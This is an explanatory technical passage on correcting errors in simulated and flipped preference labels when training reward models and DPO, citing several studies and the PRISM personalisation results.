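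Mixing in simulated labels reduced the error on the offensiveness and safety datasets, where people disagree a lot, but brought little or no benefit for politeness and none for doctors' communication. On offensiveness and safety, randomly chosen personas helped more than personas chosen to represent contrasting groups, which suggests that much of the gain came from having more labels rather than from better coverage of particular groups.

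Weighting a label changes how much it counts but doesn't correct it. If a model exaggerates a group's ratings, a low weight reduces the damage and a high weight increases it. The formula can give its highest weights to rare groups, which have the fewest human ratings to detect the exaggeration with. Mixing human and simulated ratings can even reverse the link between an attribute and the ratings. In the politeness ratings that Occhipinti and colleagues compared, the gap between Black and White annotators was 2.9 points among people and −4.8 in the simulation, so an equal mix would show a gap of about −1. Xu and colleagues measured the error in individual ratings, so their results do not show whether gaps like this became more accurate.

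### Training that allows for flipped labels

The repairs so far change the data. Another approach keeps the wrong labels and changes the *loss*, the penalty that training tries to minimise. For a recorded preference for A over B, the usual loss is

$$\ell(A \succ B) = -\log P(A \text{ preferred to } B)$$

with the probability taken from the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose that every label has the same known probability $f$ of being the reverse of the true choice. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the usual loss with

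$$\ell_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-f)\,\ell(\text{choice as recorded}) - f\,\ell(\text{choice reversed})}{1-2f}$$

This loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the true choice. With a flip rate $f$ of 15%, each label adds 1.21 times the loss for the recorded choice and subtracts 0.21 times the loss for its reverse. If 60% of people prefer A, the flips reduce the recorded share to 57%. The total weight on A is then 0.57 × 1.21 − 0.43 × 0.21, or 0.60, the true share. The loss makes the same correction to the share as the earlier misclassification formula, without changing any individual label, and $1-2f$ is the factor by which equal error rates shrink a gap.

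Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that training with this correction needs roughly $1/(1-2f)^2$ times as many labels to reach the same accuracy, where $f$ is the flip rate. That is about twice as many at a flip rate of 15% and 25 times as many at 40%.

They tested the loss by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, after flipping 40% of the preference labels at random. A separate classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1. When they trained a reward model first, the final reviews scored 0.78 with the usual loss, 0.94 with the corrected one and 0.99 with clean labels. They also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the choices without a separate reward model, and the reviews scored 0.88 with the usual loss and 0.99 with the corrected one. So this kind of correction can work on a reward model when the flips are random and equally likely for every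 pair.

Simulated annotators' error rates differ between groups. In the earlier example of a false 5-point age gap, the simulation makes more mistakes for older annotators than for younger ones. MC-SIMEX enlarged that gap when it used the average error rates for everyone. A loss with a single flip rate also enlarges it, to 7.7 points at the average rate of 17.5%.

Correcting with a single flip rate multiplies every share's distance from 50% by the same factor, $1/(1-2f)$, so it can enlarge a gap between groups but never shrink or reverse one. The developer wants this when random mistakes in the simulation have weakened a link, but if the simulation has exaggerated a link through a stereotype, the correction exaggerates it further.

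### Finding the wrong labels

Some newer methods let the flip rate vary. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss in which the rate depends on the prompt and the two answers. A developer could in principle make the rate depend on the annotator's age or country too, but estimating the rates would require human choices from each group, as with MC-SIMEX.

Other methods look for individual labels that are probably wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each label a weight between 0 and 1. A label that agrees with the model being trained keeps a weight of 1, while the weight of a label that strongly contradicts the model can fall to 0, which reverses the label. When the researchers fine-tuned a language model with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, its performance did not fall as the flip rate rose.

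They also prove that a single label gives little evidence of whether it was flipped. Suppose 73% of people prefer A, a label records a preference for B, and each label has a 50% chance of being flipped. Even someone who knew the 73% figure would be wrong 27% of the time about whether that label was flipped. Real detectors face the same difficulty. With 20% of labels flipped, the detector in *PLC-DPO* (2026) gave a flipped label a higher suspicion score than an intact one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

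A more serious danger for attribute links is that these methods treat disagreement with the trained model as a sign of error, and a model trained on pooled labels mostly reflects the majority. If older annotators prefer B while most people prefer A, their correct labels will look flipped. Reversing them would erase the difference that the developer wanted to keep.

Checking the trained model's accuracy may not expose the damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped growing shares of the labels in a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. Swapping about 16% of them halved one reward model's average score difference between chosen and rejected answers, and another model's difference halved at about 33%. Accuracy, measured as the share of pairs ranked correctly, did not track this loss.

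### Using human labels to correct the loss

The additive correction from the previous section also works on a loss. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, calculate the DPO loss on all the AI-labelled pairs. They then take a smaller set of pairs that have both human and AI labels, subtract the loss with AI labels from the loss with human labels, and add the result to the first loss.

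If the human-labelled answers came from a different chatbot, the method also reweights them to resemble the AI-labelled ones. The method doesn't assume the judge's mistakes are random, as a correction based on a single flip rate does. If the judge prefers long answers, that bias shows up in the human labels and the extra term counteracts it.

Xia and colleagues tested the method on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue. It did better than simply mixing human and AI labels, and on all three tasks it came close to the results of training on clean labels. In some tests, another model stood in for the human annotators.

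This is the closest existing test of a statistical correction on preference training with AI labels. However, the AI judge had no persona and the loss contains no annotator attributes, so the method corrects the average preference but not the differences between groups. To correct those differences, a developer would have to train a model that takes the annotator's attributes as input and estimate the extra term well enough for each group. That would require the same scarce human labels needed to estimate an age gap precisely.

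There seems to be no published study that trains a reward model on persona-prompted labels, applies any of these corrections, and checks whether the model's scores reproduce the differences between real groups, so the evidence that a correction would work for such a reward model is indirect.

### How much training gains from knowing the person

PRISM-X offers some evidence of how useful accurate individual labels are. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the real PRISM ratings. The pooled version learned from everyone's choices together. The personalised version also learned a short numerical code for each participant, which it used when talking to that person. Participants then compared these two with the experiment's other two chatbots, without knowing which was which.

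| Chatbot | Share of first choices after one reply | Rating compared with standard Llama (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Standard Llama | 22.0% | 0 |
| Personal information in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Personalised training beat pooled training by 1.46 points. The difference in ratings was statistically significant, but the difference in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no detectable difference in how often people ranked each model first after a full conversation. Pooled training alone achieved three-quarters of personalised training's improvement over standard Llama.

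The personalised model learned from the real person's own ratings, which contain more information about that person than age, sex and country do. If those ratings added only 1.46 points, perfectly restored attribute links would probably add less, at least for the average participant and with this training method. Errors in simulating what most people like would matter more. For example, a simulation that wrongly favours long answers for everyone could be worse for a developer than one that halves the preference gap between age groups.

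The results for the prompted chatbots support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Chatbots given only demographic facts had an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for those also given a summary of the participant's earlier conversations and preferences. Both kinds wrote shorter replies, which participants liked less, so the low ratings are only weak evidence that the personal information was useless.

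Kirk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small margin. People's tastes may overlap a great deal, or participants may have returned to their old topics, on which the pooled model had already learned from people with similar interests. The original dataset also has only about 46 ratings per person, which may be too few to learn an individual's tastes well.

The average gain can be smaller than the gain for people with unusual preferences, such as the 30% of users in Aouad and colleagues' example who strongly preferred the answer that pooled training ranked lower. A personalised model trained on correct labels for those users could give them that answer.
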